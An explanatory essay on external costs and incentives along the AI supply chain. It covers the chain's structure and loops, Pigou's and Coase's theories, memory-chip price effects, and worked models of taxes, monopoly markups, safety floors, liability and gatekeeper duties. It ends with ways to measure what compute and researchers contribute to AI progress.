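# Externalities and incentives along the AI supply chain

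## The AI supply chain and the idea of an external cost

The AI supply chain is the network of organisations and people that supply chips, power, data, research, money and models for AI systems. Each kind of supplier, such as chip makers or cloud companies, is one link in the chain. An external cost, or externality, is a cost of an activity that falls on people outside the transaction and is not included in the price. An external benefit is a gain that outsiders receive without paying for it. Economists have debated externalities for about a century, usually with examples such as factory smoke or straying cattle. AI suppliers create familiar externalities, such as pollution from power plants. They also create a newer kind, because every link helps set the pace of AI progress, and a faster pace may help or harm people who took no part in the transactions.

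### From chip-making tools to the chatbot

The Dutch company ASML sells chip factories the lithography machines that print circuit patterns onto silicon. According to the OECD's *Competition in artificial intelligence infrastructure*, ASML supplies every manufacturer of AI chips, and no other firm sells the extreme-ultraviolet machines that the newest generations of chips require. Cadence and Synopsys sell software for designing the chips. Nvidia, the largest designer, sells graphics processing units (GPUs), processors that carry out many calculations at once, to cloud companies and AI developers. Nvidia owns no chip factories. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes chips for Nvidia and most of its rivals. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make memory chips for AI-chip designers and for makers of phones and laptops.

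The chips go into data centres, which need a lot of electricity and a way to keep the chips cool. Electricity is the largest running cost for data-centre operators, who buy it from power companies. Many operators also buy water for cooling. Cloud companies, especially Amazon, Microsoft and Google, rent out compute, the processing power that developers use to build, train and run AI models.

Developers get much of their data without buying it. They copy text and pictures from the open web, usually without a contract with the people who made them or any payment to them. Some data owners do charge. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate of around $70 million for OpenAI's agreement with the discussion site Reddit. Companies such as Scale AI and Mercor sell developers made-to-order data, and rely on data workers who are paid to label, write, check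 or rate examples.

Researchers sell their labour to developers and universities, and give away much of what they discover by publishing it. Investors provide money in return for shares or interest. Model developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Mistral sell access to the models they build with these inputs. Deployers, such as a firm that makes hospital software, build those models into products, which they sell to the final user.

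### A network with loops

Researchers draw the AI supply chain as a graph, a set of points with arrows between them, because goods, data and money do not move along it in a single line. Cen and colleagues write the graph as G = (V, E), where V is the set of organisations and E is the set of links between them. An arrow (u, v) runs from u to v when u provides inputs that materially enable v's work on AI, which makes u upstream of v and v downstream of u. When the relationship is mutual, as in a partnership, the graph includes both (u, v) and (v, u).

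Upstream means closer to the raw inputs and downstream means closer to the final user, always relative to a particular partner. Microsoft is upstream of OpenAI when it rents out computers to it and downstream when it puts OpenAI's models into its own products. Cen and colleagues score organisations by their position in the graph of who supplies whom. TSMC is furthest upstream and the United States, as a buyer, is furthest downstream. The scores are based on public documents found by searching for 36 model developers, so they miss private deals and have less evidence behind them for organisations further from those developers.

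*AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen and colleagues, 2025) applies the same mathematics to models and datasets. These are the points, and an arrow stands for the operation that makes one out of another. Suppose a company trains a general model on a large dataset, and a hospital-software firm then adjusts that model using patient records. The general model and the patient records are the parents of the finished tool, and the original dataset is a more distant ancestor.

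The graph of organisations shows whom a government could tax or a plaintiff could sue over a cost, and the graph of components shows why it may be hard to pick the right organisation. Hopkins and colleagues liken a trained model to a blended soup rather than a toy built of Lego bricks, because nobody can take the finished model apart and see what each component did.

A loop is a path of arrows that leads back to its starting point, so "upstream" and "downstream" have no clear meaning inside it. Data moves in such loops. Gambacorta and Shreeti, economists at the Bank for International Settlements, describe a "cloud-model-data loop" in which large technology companies use their computers and their customers' data to build better models, which attract more use and so produce more data. Hopkins and colleagues describe a loop that can form without anyone planning it, in which a language model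 writes articles, somebody posts them online, and the developer later scrapes them to train the next version.

Money also circulates along the chain, as suppliers invest in companies that buy from them directly or indirectly. ASML, which is several steps upstream of Mistral, invested €1.3 billion in it in September 2025 for a stake of about 11%, and the two agreed to explore using Mistral's models in ASML's products and research. Nvidia has invested in xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which is now part of SpaceX. xAI's Colossus supercomputer runs on Nvidia chips. Microsoft has invested more than $13 billion in OpenAI, which committed in 2025 to buying another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. According to the OECD, Nvidia has also promised to buy, through 2032, any capacity that CoreWeave, a cloud company in which it holds shares, cannot sell.

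These loops give chip makers more reason to want a rapid build-out. A chip maker that owns part of a developer gains both when the developer buys chips and when the developer's value rises, while a seller with no stake gains only from the sale.

Every organisation in the graph is linked to at least one other by an arrow, which represents a contract, a payment or a shareholding. The theory of external costs is about people who may be affected even though they have no such link, like a family that lives beside a data centre's power plant and may breathe its exhaust.

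### Pigou's tax

Helbling (2010) notes in *What Are Externalities?*, a primer for the International Monetary Fund, that what people buy, make and invest in often affects others who take no part in the transaction. When those effects are large and prices do not reflect them, people base their decisions on the wrong prices.

The classic treatment is *The Economics of Welfare* by the English economist Arthur Pigou, which compares an investment's private net product, meaning what the investor gets from it, with its social net product, meaning what everyone gets from it, including the investor. A factory owner who fills a town with smoke collects the revenue, while the townspeople pay for extra washing, extra lighting and damaged buildings. The private product exceeds the social product, so self-interest leads to too much investment. When the social product is larger, self-interest leads to too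 little. A lighthouse, for example, also helps ships that pay no toll. Pigou thought the most important case of this kind was scientific research, whose useful results often spread to people who never paid for them.

His remedy was for the state to tax the first sort of activity and subsidise the second. In the textbook version of the tax, a firm produces a quantity q at a price p, c(q) is the firm's own cost of producing one more unit, and h(q) is the harm that one more unit does to outsiders. A competitive firm expands until p = c(q). The best outcome for society is where p = c(q) + h(q), which is a smaller quantity whenever h is positive. A tax per unit equal to h at that smaller quantity makes the firm stop there, even if it does not care about the harm.

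To use the formula, whoever sets the tax has to estimate h. Researchers know how to do this for soot, though it takes a lot of work. For AI acceleration, an increase in the speed at which AI capabilities improve, people disagree even about whether h is positive or negative. A better chip may lead to an earlier medical discovery, but it may also leave less time to make powerful systems safe. Until someone can say which effect is larger, Pigou's theory doesn't determine whether a supplier should pay a tax or receive a subsidy for its effect on the pace of AI progress.

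### Coase's reply

The British economist Ronald Coase thought this way of framing the question was misleading. In *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960), he pointed out that preventing harm to one party harms the other. Smoke from a factory hurts the neighbours, but banning the smoke hurts the factory and its customers. The task is to avoid the more serious harm, so the factory is not always the party that should give way.

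His main example is a cattle-raiser whose animals stray onto a farmer's land. Two steers destroy three tons of crops a year and three destroy six, so if a ton is worth $1, the third steer adds $3 of damage. If the law makes the cattle-raiser pay for damage, he keeps a third steer only if it earns him more than $3 beyond his other costs. If he doesn't have to pay, the farmer will offer him up to $3 to get rid of the third steer, and he gives up that $3 if he keeps the animal. The herd ends up the same size under either rule, and the law affects only who pays whom.

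Bargaining can also lead to cheaper solutions than a simple rule of compensation. In another of Coase's examples, the farmer spends $10 to grow a crop worth $12, a gain of $2, while the cattle do $3 of damage, which their owner must pay for. Both men do better if the cattle-raiser pays the farmer between $2 and $3 to leave the field unplanted. Similarly, a data centre's owner could pay a neighbour to move away if moving cost less than cleaner equipment.

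All this assumes clear rights and costless bargaining, and Coase called the second assumption very unrealistic. People have to find each other, negotiate, draw up a contract and check that everyone keeps to it. When these transaction costs exceed the gain from a deal, no deal happens, and the law's initial allocation of rights stays in place. Many readers missed this point, and *Understanding the Problem of Social Cost* recounts that economists were drawn to the first four sections of Coase's article, which take up seven and a half of its forty-four pages, and paid less attention to the rest.

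Private bargaining is impractical for most outsiders to the AI supply chain. One farm and one data centre that share a well could probably reach an agreement. Ten thousand households breathing exhaust would have to identify its source, put a value on the harm to their health and agree on a joint offer. Each household would also know that it would get the cleaner air whether or not it contributed. Making the polluter pay the households instead helps little. *Market successes and failures*, from the textbook CORE Econ, considers making drivers pay everyone their driving harms, but a power plant that tried this would still have to deal with thousands of households. People who will live with the effects of today's models in twenty years cannot take part in the bargaining at all. For creators, even the legal rights they would bargain over are unclear, because courts are still deciding when a developer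 needs permission to train on somebody's work.

Coase believed that economists overrated regulation, which has costs and can go wrong, so he did not conclude that the state should always step in. But he allowed that regulation was most likely to help where a nuisance affects many people, as smoke usually does.

### A neighbour's asthma and a dearer memory chip

Many people lose from the growth of AI without bearing an external cost in the sense that matters for Pigou's tax. By contrast, if exhaust from a developer's gas turbines worsens the asthma of a man who lives nearby, his illness is a real loss, because nobody else's health improves as a result. Turbines are a current concern, and xAI has agreed with Mississippi's environmental regulator to remove all its temporary turbines by July 2027, according to a news report of August 2026 in the dataset of Cen and colleagues.

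A student who needs a laptop may pay more for it because of demand for AI. Chip makers have shifted scarce memory capacity towards AI, where margins are higher, and *New report warns AI data center boom squeezes memory-chip supply* (McGreevy, 2026) relays a warning that phones, computers and cars could all cost more as a result. TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets as demand for AI data centers drives 369% year-over-year* reports, using figures from the research firm Counterpoint, that worldwide revenue from DRAM, the standard working memory of computers, rose 369% in a year to nearly $200 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Shipments rose only about 4%, which implies that the average price rose to about four and a half times its level a year earlier. Asharq Al-Awsat's *AI Keeps Consumer Prices High in 'RAMaggedon' Chip Crunch* (2026) describes a Hong Kong computer shop that pinned articles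 about the shortage beside its price list to placate puzzled customers. Samsung's finance chief expects supply to stay tight through 2028.

The student is worse off, perhaps by more than the man with asthma in money terms. But every extra dollar she pays for memory goes to a seller. Economists call a loss like hers a price effect, or pecuniary externality, because it comes only through a changed market price and is matched by a gain to sellers. Pigou met the same confusion in cases where producers lost. Canal owners wanted the early railways to compensate them for lost business, and towns held back electric lighting to protect their gas works. He answered that customers gained whatever the old producers lost through lower prices.

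A price effect can still be unfair, and a government may want to help the people who lose by it. The claim that gains and losses match also assumes competition. If three memory makers can hold back supply to keep the price up, the laptops that nobody builds are a true loss, but one caused by market power. A price effect is not a reason to tax AI companies until memory is cheap again. The distinction also matters for creators. An illustrator who loses commissions to cheaper machine-made pictures is in the canal owner's position. She has a different complaint if somebody used her own pictures as training data without paying for them.

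The main costs at issue are these:

| Cost | Who causes it | Who bears it |
|---|---|---|
| Air pollution from power generation | Power companies, data-centre operators | People who live downwind |
| Greenhouse-gas emissions | Power companies, chip factories, data-centre operators | People everywhere, including later generations |
| Use of scarce water | Data-centre operators, power plants | Other users of the same supply |
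| Unpaid use of creative work | Model developers, firms that collect data | Writers, artists and other creators |
| Distress from disturbing material | Model developers, data-work firms | Data workers and their families |
| Accidents, misuse and less time to prepare for new AI systems | Developers and deployers, and any supplier that speeds them up | The general public |
| Dearer memory chips (mostly a price effect) | AI companies that buy memory | Buyers of phones, laptops and cars |

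Data workers are an awkward case because they have a contract. Their wage may already compensate them for the distress the job causes if they knew what it involved and could turn it down, but it may not if they did not know or had no other work.

Putting amounts in such a table, and deciding what to do about them, requires answering three questions about each link. The first is how much a chip maker, researcher or investor adds to the pace of AI progress beyond what a rival would have added in its place. The second is who bears the harm and any charge on it, since a firm that owes a tax can often pass it on to its customers or workers. The third is whether a tax, a contract term or a legal duty could change a supplier's behaviour, when the supplier may be able to move its business somewhere the rule does not reach.

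## Economic models of taxes, markups and safety effort along a chain

A government could charge the chip maker, the cloud company or the user for the harm AI services do to outsiders. It could instead require one of them to make the product safer. Economists study choices like these with small models in which most of the numbers are invented. These models can't measure anything, but they can show which facts about a supply chain would make one choice better than another.

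### The same tax at three links

In a simple example, a chip maker sells chips to a cloud company, which uses them to sell an AI service. Each unit of service needs exactly one chip, however much chips cost, an assumption economists call fixed proportions. A chip costs $20 to make, and the cloud company spends another $10 per unit on power and staff. At a price of P dollars, users buy Q = 100 − P units of service. Each unit also does $10 of harm to outsiders, for example through power plant exhaust.

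Suppose many firms compete at each link, so none can charge more than cost for long. Chips sell for $20, the service sells for $30, and users buy 70 units. That is too many, because the last unit is worth only about $30 to its buyer and costs society $40. The efficient quantity is 60, where the last unit is worth $40.

A tax of $10 per unit reduces output to 60 whichever link pays it. If the chip maker pays, the price of chips rises to $30 and the price of the service to $40. If the cloud company pays, chips stay at $20, but the service still has to sell for $40 to cover costs. If users pay, they give the cloud company $30 and the government $10, so the service still costs them $40. In the supply-and-demand diagrams in LibreTexts' *Externality Taxes*, a tax on the seller raises the supply curve and a tax on the buyer lowers the demand curve, but the quantity sold is the same in both cases.

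Users bear all of this tax, whoever formally pays it, because each chip costs $20 to produce no matter how many are made. They lose $600 to the tax and $50 of value from the ten units they no longer buy, for a total of $650. The government collects the $600 and outsiders suffer $100 less harm, so society gains $50 overall.

The burden of the tax falls differently when factories are already full. If they can make only 50 chips, users bid the price of the service up to $50, and a chip sells for $40, twice its cost. A $10 tax then comes entirely out of the chip makers' profits and changes neither the price to users nor the number of units sold. Memory chips in 2026 look more like this case, since a very large rise in price led to few extra shipments. A tax on them would probably have raised money from their makers without reducing the harm much, at least until the makers decided whether to build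 new factories.

If it makes no difference which link in the chain is taxed, a government can tax one with only a handful of firms instead of collecting from millions of users. But the result depends on several assumptions, and the AI supply chain violates some of them.

### Where the choice of link matters

Fixed proportions is the most fragile assumption. In *Externalities and Corrective Taxes*, Plott considered a factory whose smoke harms a neighbouring business. He thought the usual advice to tax the factory's product was a mistake except under restrictive conditions, because the harm comes from the smoke.

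Suppose, in the example, that cleaner power would add $4 to the cost of each unit of service and remove all the harm. A tax on chips gives the cloud company no reason to switch, so it sells 60 units and outsiders still suffer $600 of harm. A $10 tax on the dirty power makes the switch worthwhile. The service then costs $34, users buy 66 units, and outsiders suffer no harm. Society is $378 better off than with the chip tax.

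Substitution also affects how much a chip tax slows AI progress. If chips become more expensive, a developer can hire more researchers to get the same capability from less compute, so the tax may slow progress by less than it cuts chip sales. A tax on the tokens that developers sell, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes for customers, would not apply to training.

Leakage can make a tax leave society worse off than no tax would. Suppose a foreign cloud company can deliver the same service for $33, and its emissions, being greenhouse gases, do the same harm per unit. A $10 tax on domestic cloud companies raises their price to $40, so every user moves abroad. Users still buy 67 units, so the harm falls by only $30. The government collects nothing and users lose about $205, which leaves society roughly $175 worse off. The tax would work if the government collected it from users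 on every unit they bought, because the foreign service would then cost them $43. It would also work if the government collected it from a chip maker that both cloud companies depended on.

In-house supply causes a similar problem. Google designs AI chips for its own data centres, and a tax on chip sales would not apply to a firm that made chips only for itself. In the example, a cloud company that made its own chips for $25 would be less efficient than the specialists, who can make them for $20. But it could offer the service for $35 while its taxed rivals had to charge $40, so it would take the whole market.

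A percentage tax has a milder version of this weakness. A 50% tax on a $20 chip raises $10, but a firm that owns both links could record a price of $10 for each chip it sells to itself and pay only $5 in tax.

### A markup that already works like a tax

Some links in the real chain have one dominant seller. James Buchanan pointed out in 1969 that this can reverse the case for a tax on pollution, because a monopolist already sells less than competing firms would. The textbook account in O'Reilly's *Market Structure and Externalities* gives the general result that a competitive market always produces too much pollution, while a market without competition may produce too much or too little.

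If the cloud companies remain competitive but a single firm makes all the chips and charges w dollars for each, the service costs w + 10 dollars and users buy 90 − w units. The chip maker's profit is (w − 20)(90 − w), which is largest at w = 55, halfway between 20 and 90. It sells 35 chips, and the service costs $65. Users buy as much as they would if chips sold at cost and the government charged a tax of $35 per chip, but the chip maker collects the money instead of the government.

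With an external cost of h dollars per chip, the efficient quantity is 70 − h, so the monopoly chip maker's 35 chips are too few whenever h is less than 35. If each chip causes $10 of harm and the government adds a $10 tax to match, the chip maker absorbs half the tax, raises its price to $60 and sells 30 chips. Outsiders gain $50 and the government collects $300, but the chip maker loses $325 and users lose $162.50, for a net loss to society of $137.50.

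A further tax helps only if the external cost per unit, h, exceeds the markup that buyers already pay. Even then, the tax that gets this monopolist to the efficient quantity is 2h − 70, not h. That is a $30 tax per chip if h is $50, but a $50 subsidy per chip if h is $10. Few governments would want to give a monopolist that subsidy. When h is $10, opening the market to rivals and charging a $10 tax would also reach the efficient quantity of 60 chips.

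Markups also add up along a chain. If the cloud company is a monopolist too, it adds its own markup to the $55 it pays for each chip. The service then costs $82.50, users buy only 17.5 units, and a tax would help only if each unit did more than $52.50 of harm.

Buchanan's argument is a serious objection to taxing AI chips for exhaust or water use. Supporters of such a tax would have to show that the harm per chip, h, exceeds the markups on it, and company accounts suggest that those markups are large. People who want the tax because they fear an AI catastrophe may put h far above any markup, in which case Buchanan's argument gives them no reason to change their minds.

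Supporters of a tax can also reply that a markup helps to pay for better chips as well as restricting sales. Suppose a new design would halve the cost of a chip from $20 to $10. The monopolist's profit would rise from $1,225 to $1,600, so it would pay up to $375 for the design. Competing firms would pay nothing for it if their rivals could copy it at once. A markup may therefore reduce compute purchases today but increase them in a few years. Exhaust depends only on the number of chips in use, but AI acceleration also depends on how much chips improve, so a large markup could speed up progress on balance.

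This reply is weaker than it seems, because protection from copying gives firms a reason to develop better chips, and a firm can have that protection without controlling the existing market. A competing firm with a patent on the new design could sell chips for just under $20, supply the whole market of 70 units and earn almost $700. It would gain more from the design than the monopolist, which already makes a good profit on the old one. Past profits may still matter if chip makers find it hard to borrow for research, but the largest ones are less likely to have that problem.

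All these calculations hold the quality of the AI service fixed. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2025) lets it vary. In the paper's model, two competing firms pay a developer to fine-tune its general-purpose model, training it further on the firms' own data. When a government pushes the firms' prices down, a better product earns them less, so they have less reason to fine-tune. Policies that promote price competition help consumers only when compute or data preparation is expensive, and subsidies for compute help them only when those costs are low. Policies that make firms compete on quality always help consumers in this model, although they reduce the firms' profits.

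Qian and colleagues study consumers and firms, and their main results don't consider harm to outsiders. But safety is also a kind of quality that depends on work at more than one link in the chain.

### Two firms and one safety level

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, study a game between a general developer, G, and a specialist, D, that adapts G's model for a field such as medicine. A regulator first announces minimum safety levels for one or both of them. G and D agree on how to share the revenue. G then brings the model to some level of safety, and D can raise it further before selling the product. If either firm walks away, both get nothing.

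In the simplest version, safety is a single number. Customers prefer a safe product, so each unit of safety earns revenue, set here at 1. A firm that adds e units pays 0.5e². Its marginal cost is therefore e, so each extra unit costs more than the last. The shares are fixed at one half each to simplify the arithmetic.

Without regulation, D adds safety until the next bit would cost more than D's half of the revenue it brings in, which happens at e = 0.5. G does the same, so the product's total safety is 1.0. Each firm's payoff is 0.5 − 0.125 = 0.375.

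Now the regulator requires D to sell a product with a safety of at least 0.8, which is below the product's current level. This makes the product less safe, because G now knows that D must reach 0.8 whatever G does. If G does nothing, D has to do all the work. D's payoff falls to 0.08, which is still better than walking away. G gets half of 0.8, or 0.40, with no effort, which is more than the 0.375 it had before.

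The table gives the results for several pairs of floors, worked out from the formulas of Laufer and colleagues with the numbers above.

| Floor on G | Floor on D | G's effort | D's effort | Safety | G's payoff | D's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| None | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.08 |
| None | 1.2 | 0.10 | 1.10 | 1.2 | 0.59 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
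| 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.355 | 0.475 |
| 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Only a weak floor backfires. With these numbers, a floor on D below 0.75 changes nothing, and one between 0.75 and 1.0 lowers the product's safety to the level of the floor. A floor of 1.2 on D alone makes the product safer, but G contributes just enough to keep D from dropping out and takes all the profit.

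Adding a floor of 0.5 on G undoes the damage. A higher floor of 0.7 on G raises safety to 1.2 and the joint payoff from 0.75 to 0.83, but it leaves G slightly worse off, so G would want compensation from D. With floors of 0.6 and 1.2, both firms gain.

In the paper, G and D bargain over the shares after they learn the floors. Laufer and colleagues prove that some floor on D backfires for any fixed split in which both firms get something. They also give one example in which the firms choose the split that maximises their joint payoff. Both cost coefficients there are 1, unregulated safety is 0.50, and the regulator sets a floor of 0.49 on D. G's share rises from one half to 351/400, or about 88%, and safety falls to 0.49.

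This drop in safety is tiny, but the shift in income is much larger. G's payoff roughly doubles, from 0.19 to 0.37, while D's payoff is zero under the formulas. D would probably not sign such a contract if it had any bargaining power. However, Laufer and colleagues report that backfiring also occurs in simulations with three other standard bargaining rules, including some that are more favorable to the weaker party.

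They also simulate 49,686 games in which the firms can invest in performance as well as safety. Safety floors backfire when they are just below the unregulated level of safety and apply mainly to D. In further simulations, a floor on D alone leads G to spend only on performance and leave safety to D. If developers behave this way, a weak rule for hospital-software firms could make general models improve faster while their developers put less work into making them safe.

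The game assumes that G has no rivals, that the regulator can measure safety exactly, and that nobody cheats. It also omits effects on outsiders. Suppose each unit of safety also spares them harm worth 0.5. The best total level of safety for everyone is then 3, with each firm contributing 1.5. The two firms would welcome floors that raised the total to 2, where their joint payoff is highest, but would oppose anything stricter. Laufer and colleagues suggest that firms may ask for regulation because it lets each of them rely on the other's effort. Even if they are right, the law the firms ask for could still be too weak for everyone else.

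### Why the firms do too little without a floor

Both firms would be better off at a safety of 2, but they stop at 1. The economist Bengt Holmström explained this kind of shortfall in *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982). When several people contribute to one product and divide all the proceeds among themselves, no way of dividing them gets everyone to work as hard as would be best for the group, because each person bears the full cost of extra effort but receives only part of what it earns. In the example, if G's share is s, G contributes s and D contributes 1 − s, so the total is always 1.

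Firms could solve the problem by paying for effort directly, but they would have to observe that effort, which is hard when the contributions are combined in one model.

Holmström's solution is to make everyone's pay depend on a joint target, and to let an outsider keep the money if the team misses it. G and D could agree to take 1 each if safety reaches 2 and nothing otherwise. This works well when people choose their effort at the same time, but in a chain G moves first. G could contribute only 0.59 and leave D to supply the remaining 1.41, the most D would be willing to do. The team would hit its target, but D would be no better off for taking part. A joint target therefore has the same weakness as a floor on D alone.

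*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) presents an alternative model and finds no backfiring. One developer serves several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use a chatbot to answer customers. If the chatbot gives bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency bears the damage to its reputation. Both the developer and the agencies can reduce such accidents by collecting more safety data and training on it.

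In Tsoy's model, each agency has its own safety target and makes up any shortfall left by the developer, so a safety floor below that target changes nothing. In the game of Laufer and colleagues, D adds a fixed amount to whatever G has done, so if G does less, the product becomes less safe until it reaches the floor. The models also differ in when payment is set. Tsoy's developer negotiates its fee after doing its safety work and can't charge as much if it has left its customers a lot to fix, whereas G's share of the revenue is settled before G does its work.

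Which model is closer to reality depends on whether specialists can make up for a developer's neglect. A travel agency can probably train a chatbot to stop giving legal advice. It is much less likely to find a hidden flaw in the developer's data, and Hopkins and colleagues warn that downstream firms may be unable to reverse choices made upstream. For risks like these, Laufer and colleagues' result seems more relevant.

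Tsoy agrees that developers may do too little safety work. A developer's safety work benefits all its customers, so its value grows with the number of customers, but the developer recovers only part of that value in fees. The developer does more safety work if it charges a subscription than if it charges by the token, because per-token charges discourage use. A minimum safety standard for the developer or its customers never reduces total safety in this model, although a very strict one might drive firms out of the market. Tsoy considers only everyday errors, not catastrophic risks, and assumes perfect enforcement.

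### Liability when a firm cannot pay

An equivalence like the one for taxes also holds for liability, the legal duty to pay for harm. In Tsoy's model, the way a regulator divides a given amount of liability between the developer and its customers doesn't affect safety or anyone's profit. If the developer has to pay for more of the accidents, it charges higher fees, just as a chip maker passes on a tax. This result requires that the developer and each customer can bargain over the customer's safety work as well as the fee.

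Everyone must also be able to pay. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, studied what happens when they can't. A person with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of harm will treat the harm as if it were $30,000, since they can't lose more than that. In Shavell's model, x is the cost of a firm's care and p(x) is the probability of an accident, which falls as x rises. If an accident does harm L, the best level of care minimises x + p(x)L. A firm with assets y smaller than L can lose at most y, so if it is risk-neutral, it minimises x + p(x)y instead.

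Suppose a faulty medical chatbot could do $100 million of harm, and that the probability of an accident is 0.25/(1 + x), where x is spending on care in millions of dollars. The best level of care costs $4 million and reduces the probability from 25% to 5%. A specialist with $16 million in assets would spend only $1 million, leaving a 12.5% chance of an accident. One with $4 million in assets would spend nothing.

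These figures assume strict liability, under which a firm pays for any accident it causes. Under a negligence rule, a firm pays only if it took less care than the law required. Shavell shows that this rule works better for firms with limited assets, because a firm that takes enough care avoids liability altogether. In the example, a specialist will spend the full $4 million on care if it has at least $25 million in assets, compared with $100 million under strict liability. But courts have to know how much care is enough, and for a new technology they may not.

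Shavell finds a problem with each of several remedies. The law could require firms to own a minimum amount of assets, but this would exclude some that could easily afford the average harm they do. In the example, a careful specialist does $5 million of harm on average, while a single accident does $100 million. Compulsory insurance would make firms pay for the average harm through their premiums, but it works only if the insurer can see how careful a firm is and set the premium to match. Otherwise an insured firm has less reason to be careful than an uninsured one, which could at least lose its own assets. Direct safety rules avoid that problem, but a firm that obeys them still doesn't pay for the remaining harm, so it may do too much of a risky activity. *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance* (Shavell, 2005) later found the same trade-offs in the first two remedies.

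A large firm could limit its liability by handing risky work to a small one. According to the abstract of *Liability and organizational choice*, scholars have long worried that higher liability encourages this. But the abstract also says that firms may hold back because a nearly insolvent contractor takes the wrong amount of care, and the extra accidents can cost more than the large firm saves. This would restrain a developer only if it bore some of the cost of those accidents.

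### Developers and cloud companies as gatekeepers

Shavell's list also includes making other parties liable if they have assets and some control over the firm that causes the harm. *Gatekeepers* (Kraakman, 1986) examines when the law should hold people liable for misconduct if they were neither the main wrongdoers nor the main beneficiaries but might have prevented it. Accountants and lawyers whose clients commit fraud are the classic case. In the AI supply chain, a cloud company could refuse to rent out its computers, and a developer could cut off a customer's access to its model.

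A liable developer would be in much the same position as Shavell's insurer. Suppose the law makes it pay the full $100 million if the specialist's chatbot causes an accident. If the developer can check how careful the specialist is, it can charge a fee that falls as care rises. The specialist then spends $4 million on care and pays $5 million in fees, which its $16 million in assets can cover. If the developer can't check, it has to assume the specialist will take no care and charge $25 million. That is more than the specialist owns, so the developer would probably turn it away. Gatekeeper liability can therefore work even when the specialist couldn't pay for the harm itself, provided the developer can check the specialist's care.

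That information is scarce, and no single firm or user has all of it. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) notes that users know best what they will do with an AI system but may not know about weaknesses discovered further up the chain. Hopkins and colleagues add that a firm usually knows its direct suppliers but may not know how more distant ones are connected. For example, a specialist might test a model on hospital records without knowing that the developer had already trained it on them, and so put too much trust in the results.

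A gatekeeper also has to be able to act on what it finds. A developer that runs its model on its own computers can watch for misuse and stop it. A developer that has published its model for anyone to download has no such control, and a chip maker has little once it has shipped the chips. If customers can easily switch to a supplier that is not liable, leakage occurs again.

Having large companies police other firms also carries a political risk. *The New Gatekeepers* describes how governments already do this by getting the companies to write inspection rights into their contracts and punish violations. This helps regulators that are short of staff, but if they design the system badly, the companies gain power without accountability. The risk is greater in AI than in many industries because the largest cloud companies also compete with some of the customers they would police.

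### Direction without size

The models are more useful for ruling out simple claims than for choosing a policy. A tax on chips does not always reduce harm, and not every safety rule is better than none. Each result depends on conditions that someone would have to check, and small changes in them can matter a lot. In the game between G and D, for example, the floor of 0.8 lowers safety when G receives half the revenue but has no effect when G receives less than 40%. A regulator may not know which case applies, because firms seldom publish how they split their revenue.

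The numbers in these examples also don't measure how large any effect would be in practice. A chip tax might slow AI progress a great deal or hardly at all, depending on how easily developers can make up for missing compute with better research or more data. Estimating how easily they can do this requires evidence about how they have used these inputs.

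## Estimates of what compute, researchers and data add to AI progress

It is hard to say what share of AI progress comes from chip makers and what share from research teams, because a new model can depend on both to exist. Researchers have tried to estimate these shares from laboratory experiments, workplace trials and company accounts. Some of their results look contradictory, mainly because they measure different things.

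### Four meanings of a contribution

Suppose a developer needs both computers and researchers to make a model. If it lacks either one, it loses 100% of the model. The two losses add up to 200%, so they can't be shares of a single total.

The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953, gives shares that add up to 100%. Each input's share is the average of what it adds when the inputs are added one at a time, in every possible order. If the computers come first, they add nothing, and the researchers then add 100%. In the other order, the computers add 100%, so each input's share is 50%.

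These shares depend on how one counts the suppliers. If the computers need a toolmaker, a chip designer and a chip factory, all irreplaceable, counting them separately gives four indispensable inputs instead of two. Each gets 25%, so the computer side's share rises from 50% to 75% even though the technology is the same.

A supplier's counterfactual contribution is the difference it makes compared with its likely replacement. For example, if switching to the likely replacement for a chip maker would reduce a developer's progress by 10%, the chip maker's counterfactual contribution is 10%, even though the model needs chips. When most suppliers have good replacements, these contributions can add up to far less than 100%.

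Average and marginal contributions differ too. If 1,000 researchers produce 200 useful ideas a year, the average contribution is one idea for every five researchers. But if they already have more ideas than their computers can test, the marginal contribution of one more researcher may be close to zero.

The right measure depends on the decision. A researcher considering quitting, or a government considering blocking one supplier, needs to know the counterfactual contribution. The marginal contribution is the relevant measure for a tax that slightly reduces everyone's chip purchases. A court dividing damages among several firms that were each necessary for the harm might want something like the Shapley value.

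### How research and compute combine

Economists usually express an input's marginal contribution as an elasticity, the percentage change in output when that input rises by 1% and the others stay fixed. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) uses elasticities to describe AI research in two stages.

In the first stage, human researchers, AI systems and experimental compute (computers for trying out ideas) raise algorithmic efficiency, A. A rises as the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls, so if a model that once took 900 chips now takes 300, A has tripled. In the second stage, A and training compute, T, determine the capabilities, C, of the next model. In the simplest version, C depends only on the product A × T, which economists call effective compute, so a developer gains as much from tripling its efficiency as from tripling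 its chips.

More capable models can then help with the next round of research, which creates a feedback loop. Let N be the new efficiency gains that research produces in a year, and let ε(N, A) be the elasticity of N with respect to A. Progress in efficiency keeps speeding up, even with a fixed number of people and chips, if

ε(N, A) + ε(N, C) × ε(C, A) > 1.

The first term measures how past discoveries make new ones easier or harder to find. Economists have found it to be well below 1 in most industries. The second term measures how strongly advances in AI speed up further AI research. If the two terms add up to less than 1, progress slows unless somebody adds more researchers or compute.

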